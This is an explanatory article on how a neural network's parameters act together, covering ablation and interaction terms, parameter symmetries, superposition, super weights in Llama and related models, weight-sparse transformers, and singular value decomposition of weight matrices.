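# Analysing how a neural network's learned parameters act together

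## Parameters, activations and joint effects

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure called training sets their values. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) puts the usual count at millions to trillions. Anyone who has a copy of a network can read every parameter's value, but a list of these values explains little because what one parameter does depends on the values of many others.

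Joint-parameter analysis studies how a neural network's parameters act together. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Some methods examine only the weights. Others measure how the network's predictions change when several parameters shift at once. Still others delete parts of the network in groups, or split the full set of parameters into pieces that each do one job.

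### Weight matrices and activations

Most parameters are entries in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) turns the vector (4, 1) into (7, 3). To get the first output number, we multiply the first row by the input, entry by entry, and add the results, which gives 2×4 + (−1)×1 = 7. The second row gives 0×4 + 3×1 = 3. Many layers then add a fixed number, called a bias, to each output. Between matrices, networks apply a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, a single matrix could replace any stack of matrices.

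The numbers 7 and 3 are activations, which are values the network computes while processing a particular input. If the input is the vector (1, 4) instead, the same matrix produces the activations −2 and 12. The activations change with the input, but the four parameters don't, because parameters are fixed after training.

It often helps to list all of a network's parameters in a single vector, called the parameter vector. Each possible setting of the parameters is then a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. The small matrix above is a point in a four-dimensional space, and changing two of its entries together moves that point diagonally.

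In a very small network, people can read the parameters directly. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* uses the example of a network with two inputs, 20 hidden units and two outputs, which has 102 parameters. Each hidden unit's two weights and bias define a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Fleuret draws these lines at successive stages of training, showing how they shift until together they divide the plane properly. In networks that process images, the first layer's weights can still be viewed as small pictures because they multiply pixels. Later layers' weights multiply activations, so pictures of them are far less informative.

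### What training optimises

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the training data. It takes many small steps, each adjusting all the parameters at once. A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The small language model that Braun and colleagues trained for their experiments reached a loss of 2.71 on text held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 7% for the correct token.

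The loss depends only on the network's predictions, not on how its parameters combine to produce them, so there is no reason to expect one parameter per task.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description of them that most interpretability research now uses. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a row from a table of learned vectors. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

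Two kinds of network part add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions, using four weight matrices:

1. The query matrix produces a vector at the current position, and the key matrix produces one at each position up to and including it.
2. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one.
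3. The value matrix produces a further vector at each position, and the head averages these vectors using the attention weights.
4. The output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it moves information from, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves. Each pair affects the head's output only through the product of its two matrices.

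The second kind of part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, handles each position separately. In the standard form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one matrix expands the stream vector into a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back.

The four-layer model of Braun and colleagues has about 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its residual stream has 768 numbers per position. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768, shared among six heads, and two MLP matrices of 768 by 3,072. That makes about 7.1 million parameters per layer and 28 million for all four. The embedding table, with 50,277 tokens, adds nearly 39 million.

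### Rank-one matrices: one direction in, one direction out

The simplest nonzero weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, which has one read direction and one write direction. If the read direction is (1, 2) and the write direction is (3, 1), multiplying each entry of the write direction by each entry of the read direction gives the matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2).

For the input (1, 1), the dot product with the read direction is 1×1 + 2×1 = 3, so the output is three times the write direction, (9, 3). For the input (2, −1), the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, so the output is zero. The output always lies along (3, 1), and only its length and sign vary with the input. A rank-one matrix of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries, but two vectors with 1,536 numbers in total describe it completely.

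Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but the split is not unique. The matrix with rows (3, 6) and (1, 4) is the example above plus a piece that reads along (0, 1) and writes (0, 2). It is also the sum of a piece that reads along (1, 0) and writes (3, 1) and a piece that reads along (0, 1) and writes (6, 4). Arithmetic alone does not determine which split, if either, matches the way a network uses the matrix.

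### Measuring a change: KL divergence and ablation

To study parameters, researchers change them and measure what happens to the predictions. One could measure the change in loss. The drawback is that a modified model may by luck do better on some texts and worse on others, and the two cancel. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by comparing the two sets of predictions directly. If the trained model gives the possible next tokens probabilities P and the modified model gives them Q, then

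KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q).

For predictions P = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0.6, 0.4) over two possible tokens, the divergence is 0.8×log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2×log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.10, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the predictions agree and positive otherwise. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, chose this measure because taking it relative to the trained model's predictions makes that model an exact minimum.

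The most common change is ablation, which removes or scales down a part of the network. Researchers may replace the part's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its output on a different prompt, and the choice can alter the result. Partial ablation multiplies the part by a number between 0 and 1. Many ablations can be described equally well as changes to activations or to parameters. For instance, Ji and colleagues remove a head by setting its share of the output matrix to zero, so it adds nothing to the stream on any input.

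Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a test of necessity, in which a behaviour depends on a part of the network if ablating that part eliminates the behaviour. A small effect is harder to interpret because the part may be unused or another part may compensate for its loss, and a single ablation cannot distinguish these cases.

### Interaction

Write E(A) for the effect of change A on some chosen measure, and E(A, B) for the effect of making both changes. The interaction is the effect of both minus the effect of each alone:

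I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B).

If the interaction term is zero, the two effects add. Multiplication is enough to make it nonzero, as *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) illustrates with a toy system that multiplies two copies of its input. If both copies are 3, the output is 9. Raising the first by 1 adds 3, and raising the second by 2 adds 6, but doing both adds 11, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects. This difference is the product of the two changes. Attention produces such terms constantly because it multiplies queries by keys, and nonlinear functions produce them between layers.

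Removing two parts can reveal a negative or positive interaction. Suppose an output of 1 requires both A and B. Removing either part lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The interaction, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, is therefore −1. If either part is sufficient, removing one has no effect, so anyone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1.

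Parameters behave in the same way. Ji and colleagues give the example of a divergence equal to (u + v)², where u and v are changes to two parameters. Changing either one alone by 1 gives a divergence of 1. Raising both by 1 gives 4, and raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1 gives 0. The interaction, which is the joint divergence minus the sum of the separate ones, is therefore +2 when the changes have the same sign and −2 when they have opposite signs. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this kind of dependence for small changes.

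Interactions of both signs occur in real models. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible ending is above 32. It measured the average logit of the endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the others. Removing the MLP block of layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered this difference by 0.374, and removing that of layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This interaction of +0.216 suggests that the two blocks partly do the same work. For the blocks of layers 0 and 2, the interaction was −0.391, because the later block depends on the earlier one and so contributes less once the earlier one is removed. *Cross-Layer Interaction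 under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applied the same formula to a head and an MLP block in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found a substantial interaction on all three prompts tested.

The joint effect of removing three parts is the sum of three single effects, three pair interactions and one term that appears only when all three are removed together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more members. These interactions can be large in total. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports on eleven heads of GPT-2 small that help the model complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Their single effects on the model's preference for the right name add up to 0.67, but removing all eleven together reduced that preference by 1.30. Removing a random set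 of eleven heads had a roughly additive effect, so the number of heads removed does not explain the excess. A full account of the excess would need 2,036 interaction terms.

### How many combinations there are

Pythia-1B, the open language model that Ji and colleagues studied, has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, 144 parts in all. These form 144×143/2 = 10,296 pairs, and a computer can test that many. Subsets are another matter, and so are pairs of single parameters:

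| Units | Number | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks in Pythia-1B | 144 | 10,296 | 2^144, about 2 × 10^43 |
| Parameters in the small model of Braun and colleagues | 67 million | about 2 × 10^15 | 2^67,000,000 |
| Parameters in a model with a billion | 10^9 | about 5 × 10^17 | 2^1,000,000,000 |

Testing every subset of 144 parts at a billion tests per second would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Storing one four-byte number for each pair among a billion parameters would require two million terabytes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that methods guaranteed to account for every interaction are infeasible for the models people want to study.

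The counts describe the worst case, though, and most combinations may not matter. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, found that relatively few interactions drive a model's output and that these usually involve only a few members. They use this to search for interactions by removing many things at once, in carefully chosen patterns, and then working out which interactions explain the results. A later version of the search also assumes that when a large group matters, its smaller subgroups probably matter too, and needs about a tenth as many ablations. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that, in tests on parts of the input, this version predicted model outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately. On a set of history questions, Butler and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers contributed almost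 independently and that interactions between heads grew in later layers. These results are encouraging, but the methods work on up to thousands of units, and a model has at least millions of parameters.

A list of 144 single effects is small enough to read, but the estimate from a list of the same kind was off by almost half for the eleven heads. A table covering every subset would be exact but impossible to build. The practical question for joint-parameter analysis is which summaries of joint behaviour are small enough to study and also accurate, meaning that they correctly predict the effects of joint changes not used to build them.

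## Why single parameters explain little

Describing each parameter separately would give the smallest summary of a network, but what it could explain is limited because different parameter settings can compute the same function, a single parameter can serve many functions, and a function can depend on many parameters.

### Different parameters, same function

Suppose f(x) = w1·w2·x. Setting (w1, w2) to (2, 0.5) gives f(x) = x, and so does (−1, −1). Every pair whose product is 1 gives this function, and these pairs form a curve in parameter space. If we know only that w1 is 2, f could still have any slope. The effect of changing w1 also depends on w2. Raising w1 by 1 changes f(x) from x to 1.5x at the first setting and to 0 at the second.

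A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the output the same on every input. Transformers have several kinds, the simplest of which reorders the hidden neurons, the entries of the longer vector inside an MLP block. To swap two neurons, we swap their rows in the first matrix, their biases, and their columns in the second matrix. The block then adds up the same contributions in a different order, so a neuron's number is only a label. One MLP block in the small language model of Braun and colleagues has 3,072 hidden neurons, which can be ordered in 3,072! ways, a number with 9,382 digits.

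A neuron with a ReLU also allows rescaling. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. For example, 4·ReLU(3x − y) and 2·ReLU(6x − 2y) are the same function, and both equal 8 when x and y are 1. GELU, a smooth function that many transformers use in place of ReLU, doesn't allow this rescaling but still allows reordering.

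An attention head's parameters can change in more ways without any effect, because only the product of the query and key matrices matters. For example, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) have a score of 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. If we add the second query entry to the first, giving (3, 2), and subtract the first key entry from the second, giving (3, −2), the score is still 9 − 4 = 5, although one key entry has changed sign. A matching change to the key can cancel any invertible mixing of the query's coordinates. (Some models rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts the mixing.) The same is true of the value and output matrices. In the small model above, each head's value vector has 128 entries, so its value and output matrices can change along 128², or 16,384, independent directions without any effect, which makes 393,216 directions across the 24 heads.

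Because of freedoms like these, the best parameter settings usually form a continuous set instead of a single point (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). The local learning coefficient, covered in a later section, measures how much freedom a trained network has near its current setting.

For some networks, we can handle symmetries by agreeing to sort the neurons by size and scale each one to a standard length, which makes individual weights comparable. Levine describes a class of networks whose function determines their weights completely, apart from a change of basis at each neuron. But the quantities that stay the same under every symmetry are combinations of weights, such as w1·w2 or the product of a query and a key matrix.

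Deleting a weight avoids part of the problem. Setting w1 to zero makes f zero whether the weights start at (2, 0.5) or (−1, −1). More generally, reordering and rescaling neurons don't change the effect of deleting a given connection. Mixing the coordinates of an attention head does change that effect, because each entry in the new matrix corresponds to a combination of entries in the old one.

### One parameter, many functions

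A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French. If a network gave each feature its own neuron, a weight attached to that neuron would concern only that feature. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly.

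Levine illustrates this with five features in two dimensions, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), feature 2 has (0.31, 0.95) and feature 3 has (−0.81, 0.59). The dot product of an activation with a feature's direction is that feature's reading. When only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the other two have readings of −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU removes the false readings and leaves 0.69 for feature 1. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the raw reading for feature 1 is 1.31, of which 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once.

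A weight in the next layer multiplies the first of the two activations. Raising this weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the result when feature 1 is active and 0.03 when feature 2 is active, but subtracts 0.08 when feature 3 is active. Editing the weight to change how the network handles one feature therefore also changes how it handles the others.

Larger networks have far more room for such packing, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows that superposition can make the loss fall rapidly as a model grows, which may help explain why language models improve so predictably with size.

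The features on one neuron of an ordinary model are hard to count because nobody knows the full list of features. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by building a model with a known list. They trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block be active at a time, which forced the neurons to specialise. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for random guessing. The researchers then trained a smaller ordinary MLP block to imitate a specialised one. Each neuron in the smaller block mixed about 150 of the specialised neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture. This is direct evidence that compression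 produces shared weights, though in a small model trained on a narrow subject.

Superposition may be less severe in practice than these examples suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation with as few active units as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a long list, and researchers developed it largely because they thought neurons were too mixed to use. The finding is a good reason to take neurons seriously as units of analysis. It is a much weaker reason to analyse single weights, because a neuron's activation depends on all its incoming weights, and each neuron in the small model of Braun and colleagues has 768 of them.

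### One function, many parameters

If 100 weights each contribute 0.01 to an output whose correct value is 1, and the loss is the squared error, deleting one weight lowers the output to 0.99 and raises the loss by 0.0001. The 100 single effects add up to 0.01, but deleting all 100 weights raises the loss by 1. Testing the weights one at a time would therefore reveal only a hundredth of their joint effect, even though none of them is redundant.

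In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that this fact corresponds to one direction in parameter space, even though it may involve several neurons in several layers. Moving the parameters along this direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact, and should not change it on other inputs. They accept that a neuron-by-neuron description of the network would be perfectly accurate, but object that it would be needlessly long and made of parts that each have several functions.

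Redundancy, which a later section covers for attention heads, further weakens single-parameter tests. When two parts are each sufficient, as in the earlier example, deleting one changes nothing, so it looks unimportant. Deleting a single weight can also make it look important even though it and another weight can be removed together without effect. If one weight adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting either changes the output by 5, but deleting both changes nothing.

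Results from pruning, which means deleting weights so that a model needs fewer computing resources, are consistent with this. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite earlier work in which researchers removed the smallest 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. Performance collapsed once the removals passed a sharp threshold.

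The pruning results may simply be due to many weights doing nothing useful. The collapse in performance doesn't rule this out, because the procedure removes the smallest weights first and reaches larger ones later. Showing redundancy requires testing weights jointly to find a group in which any one weight can be removed without harm, but removing all of them does damage.

### What follows from the argument

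The value of a single weight has no fixed meaning. Its effect depends on the other weights, the choice of coordinates and the features active in the current input. A small effect may only mean that the weight acts together with many others.

Weights can still have structure. Levine reports that a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2, learns an algorithm based on waves of different frequencies, which researchers can find in the weights. They can identify a wave from a whole row of entries, but not from a single entry of 0.31, which could belong to a wave of almost any frequency.

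Two results seem to contradict the argument that single parameters explain little. In some large language models, deleting one particular weight destroys the model's ability to produce coherent text. And OpenAI has trained transformers with so few connections that people can read each connection individually.

### Super weights

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied several open models, including Meta's Llama-7B, which has seven billion parameters. They set one of its parameters to zero and measured the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5.67 corresponds to a typical probability of 18% for the correct token.

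| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain its importance. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model they examined.

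Explaining the super weight's effect involves many other parameters. Each of Llama's MLP blocks reads the residual stream with two matrices, passes one result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix, the down projection, writes the product back to the residual stream. The super weight is in the down projection of an early layer. It multiplies an activation that is already large, producing an enormous value in one coordinate of the residual stream, which every later layer receives. Deleting the weight shrank this value by 75%. Restoring the value while leaving the weight deleted recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight has other effects too.

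*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the large activation one step further back in Llama-2. Neuron 7890 has unusually large incoming weights, and the first token of a text matches them closely. The neuron's activation then passes into a few coordinates of the residual stream, including coordinate 2533. Yu and colleagues list the same two numbers, 2533 and 7890, as the coordinates of the super weight in Llama-2 7B. Wang et al. (2025) give a related explanation in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, tracing tokens' extreme activations to the input direction that a layer's matrices jointly amplify most.

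Later tests have confirmed the effect without settling how common it is. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the published super weights in five models, and all five collapsed. Deleting two weights from the small open model OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. They also deleted the largest weights in five other models, saw almost no change, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. That conclusion goes too far, because Yu and colleagues locate super weights by spikes in activation, and had already shown that deleting large weights usually does little harm. The other five models may have super weights among those that were not deleted.

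Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, may be less vulnerable. In a company blog post titled *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that three such models still wrote coherent text after losing their candidate super weights, while Qwen3-MoE did not. The weights whose removal caused the damage were in the same few blocks that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. The blog's accuracy test used only 570 questions, so its results are tentative.

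An important weight is also not necessarily a useful one to adjust. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 weights they ranked highest as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64%, and a low-rank update, which changes every entry in those matrices in a coordinated way, raised it to 69%. The random-weight and low-rank results each come from a single run.

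Super weights disprove the general claim that changing one parameter shows little, but the rest of the argument still holds, as the symmetries show. We can double the weights that feed the super weight's neuron through the ungated matrix, halve the neuron's outgoing weights, and get the same outputs with a super weight half the size.

We can even make the super weight disappear by rotating the residual stream. Llama normalises the stream by its length, which rotation does not change. We can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the output, provided we first move the learned scale factors into neighbouring matrices. In Llama-7B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random rotation would spread the super weight over 4,096 entries, each typically about one sixty-fourth of its size. Deleting any one of them would remove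 only a small part of the signal. The rank-one piece that reads one neuron and writes in one direction would remain critical.

Joint summaries can also miss a super weight, the entry on which the model depends most, even when they capture most of the matrix that contains it. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that a low-rank approximation, which keeps a limited number of a matrix's rank-one pieces, needed at least 1,500 pieces to recover the super weight of Llama-2 7B.

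### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed how models are trained instead of how they are analysed. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced how many entries could stay nonzero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections.

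To find the connections behind a behaviour, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and points where a part reads from or writes to the residual stream) that still performed well with every other node frozen at its average activation. They call this set and its connections a circuit. On average, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss.

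The circuit that closes a quoted string has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that its four main parts have to the rest of the network.

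Another circuit decides how many brackets should close a list. It averages a bracket signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size. But the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and the team thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

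Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem in their survey of November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained sparse models with about 416 million parameters to suggest steps in computer-checked proofs. The sparsest had 90% of its weights set to zero, leaving about 42 million nonzero weights, and was still much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest model.

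It is also uncertain how well the circuits describe the models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the computations the full models perform. Gao and colleagues had shown that deleting a circuit severely harms performance on its task, so its nodes matter. But they acknowledged that freezing the other nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of whether the circuit works the same way as the model.

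In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To check the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if restoring it there undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else instead undid at most 25%, and the result held across ten samples of text.

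In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on short stories. The rate was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another ordinary model. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so the test probably misses some weights that have a clear role. Even a weight that passes has only a description of when it matters, not of what it computes.

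The argument applies to networks trained in the usual way, because sparsity in weight-sparse transformers weakens two of its premises. A neuron with few connections is less able to serve many features, and mixing the coordinates of an attention head would generally turn zeros into nonzero values, so the zeros largely fix the choice of coordinates. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the more readable model failed the single-weight test. The researchers could make sense of each of the nine connections in the string-closing circuit because they had already worked out what the nodes at its two ends do.

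## What can be computed from the weights alone

Training removed most of the weights in OpenAI's sparse transformers, which made the remaining ones readable. In an ordinary model, anyone looking for structure has to summarise many weights at once. The summaries that take the least compute don't require text, training data or running the model. They use the main directions of a matrix, the product of two matrices, statistics of a whole matrix, or the difference between two versions of a model.

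### Singular value decomposition

A matrix splits into rank-one pieces in many ways. The singular value decomposition (SVD) picks one split by requiring the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the write directions too:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a read direction and each u is a write direction, both of length 1. Each σ is a positive number, called a singular value, that scales the piece's output. By convention, the pieces are listed from largest σ to smallest.

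The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns (1, 1) into (3, 9), and the perpendicular input (1, −1) into (3, −1). The two outputs are also perpendicular, since 3×3 + 9×(−1) = 0, so these inputs point along the read directions. The first input has length 1.41 and its output has length 9.49, so the first singular value is their ratio, 6.71. The second is 3.16/1.41, or 2.24. The original matrix is the sum of two pieces, one with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and the other with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

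For larger matrices, a computer finds the read directions as the eigenvectors of WᵀW. The eigenvalues are the squared singular values, which for this W are 45 and 5. They add up to 50, the sum of the squared entries of W, so the first piece accounts for 90% of that sum. No other rank-one matrix is closer to W in squared error.

Rotating the input coordinates changes the individual entries of W but not its singular values. Suppose we rotate them by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2. To produce the same outputs, the matrix must now have rows (2.12, −2.12) and (6.36, 0.71). Every entry has changed, and none is zero any more. The singular values are still 6.71 and 2.24, and the read directions, written in the new coordinates, respond to the same inputs as before. A rotation of the residual stream can therefore spread Llama's super weight over thousands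 of entries without changing the singular values of the matrix that contains it. Reordering neurons only reorders the entries of the singular vectors.

Some changes to the weights alter the SVD without changing what the network computes. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, for example, changes the singular values and directions of the matrices before and after it. When two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane spanned by their singular vectors is equally valid, and if the values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way. An individual direction is therefore most meaningful when its singular value is well separated from its neighbours.

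### Query-key and output-value products

The SVD of an attention head's query matrix has a more basic defect, because it changes when we mix the query's coordinates, which need not affect the head's scores. Multiplying the query and key matrices removes the problem. Let x be the residual stream at the current position and y the stream at an earlier one. The query is W_Q x and the key is W_K y, so their dot product is

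score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y.

An attention head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. If we replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K, for any invertible M, the product stays the same because the M's cancel. In models that rotate queries and keys according to position, the rotation comes between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so each distance between tokens has its own product.

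The same argument applies to the information a head moves. The head's output is the attention-weighted sum of W_O W_V y over the positions it attends to. Replacing W_V with MW_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves W_O W_V unchanged.

Counting dimensions confirms that the product of a head's value and output matrices has no redundancy left. In the small language model of Braun and colleagues, one head's two matrices have 196,608 entries in total, which can vary along 16,384 independent directions without changing the product. That leaves 180,224 directions that do change it. The product is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 128, and the set of all such matrices has the same number of dimensions, 128×(768 + 768 − 128) = 180,224.

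An output-value product reads from and writes to the residual stream, so we can compare an early head's write directions with a later part's read directions to see whether the head could feed that part. A query-key product takes two stream vectors and returns a score. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that query and key pieces need separate treatment because neither reads what the other writes.

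### Reading singular vectors as words

The write directions of an output-value product lie in the residual stream, so we can apply the model's last matrix to them directly. For each direction, this gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the direction is about.

Researchers tried this in 2022 on GPT-2 medium. In one head of layer 22 of 24, one direction gave words about fire and another gave words about ice. Random matrices gave no such themes. They also labelled 960 directions from the MLP input matrices by hand and found that clear themes became more common in later layers. When they used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, it gave a theme for roughly 70% to 80% of them, though they warned that GPT-3 tended to label even meaningless lists with themes. The method never worked for query-key products,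 perhaps because attention often depends more on grammar and position than on topic.

A list of related words is weak evidence about computation. It shows which tokens a direction would promote if it went straight to the output, but not whether any input activates the direction or what later layers do with it. The researchers therefore deleted single directions. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered that word's probability much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because several layers did similar work.

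Later studies used the same decomposition and looked for better ways to test it. *Beyond Components* splits attention heads and MLP blocks into singular directions and examines them on tasks for which researchers had already identified the main components involved. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies the SVD to MLP matrices instead of using sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train.

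Superposition limits all these methods. The SVD of a matrix with 768 rows gives at most 768 directions, all perpendicular, which is too few to give each feature its own direction in a network with superposition. In Levine's example of five features arranged as a pentagon, the SVD could return only two directions, so at least three of the features would match neither.

### Why small singular values can matter

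Reading only the first few directions can miss others that matter to the output. A singular value measures only how much the matrix stretches a direction, and the effect on the output also depends on how strongly the input points that way. For the input (10, −8), the first piece of the example matrix contributes (3, 9) and the second contributes (27, −9). The second piece's contribution is three times as long, although its singular value is only a third as large. Later layers may also be much more sensitive to one write direction than to another.

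Random-matrix theory offers another way to decide which singular values deserve attention. Suppose a large matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no greater than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Nearly all its singular values then lie between s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m), and within this band their density at a value ν follows the Marchenko–Pastur law:

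P(ν) = √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π s² m ν),

where ν₋ and ν₊ are the two ends of the band. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix with s = 0.02, the band runs from 0.55 to 1.66. Since training usually starts from random matrices, values outside the band are a sign of learning.

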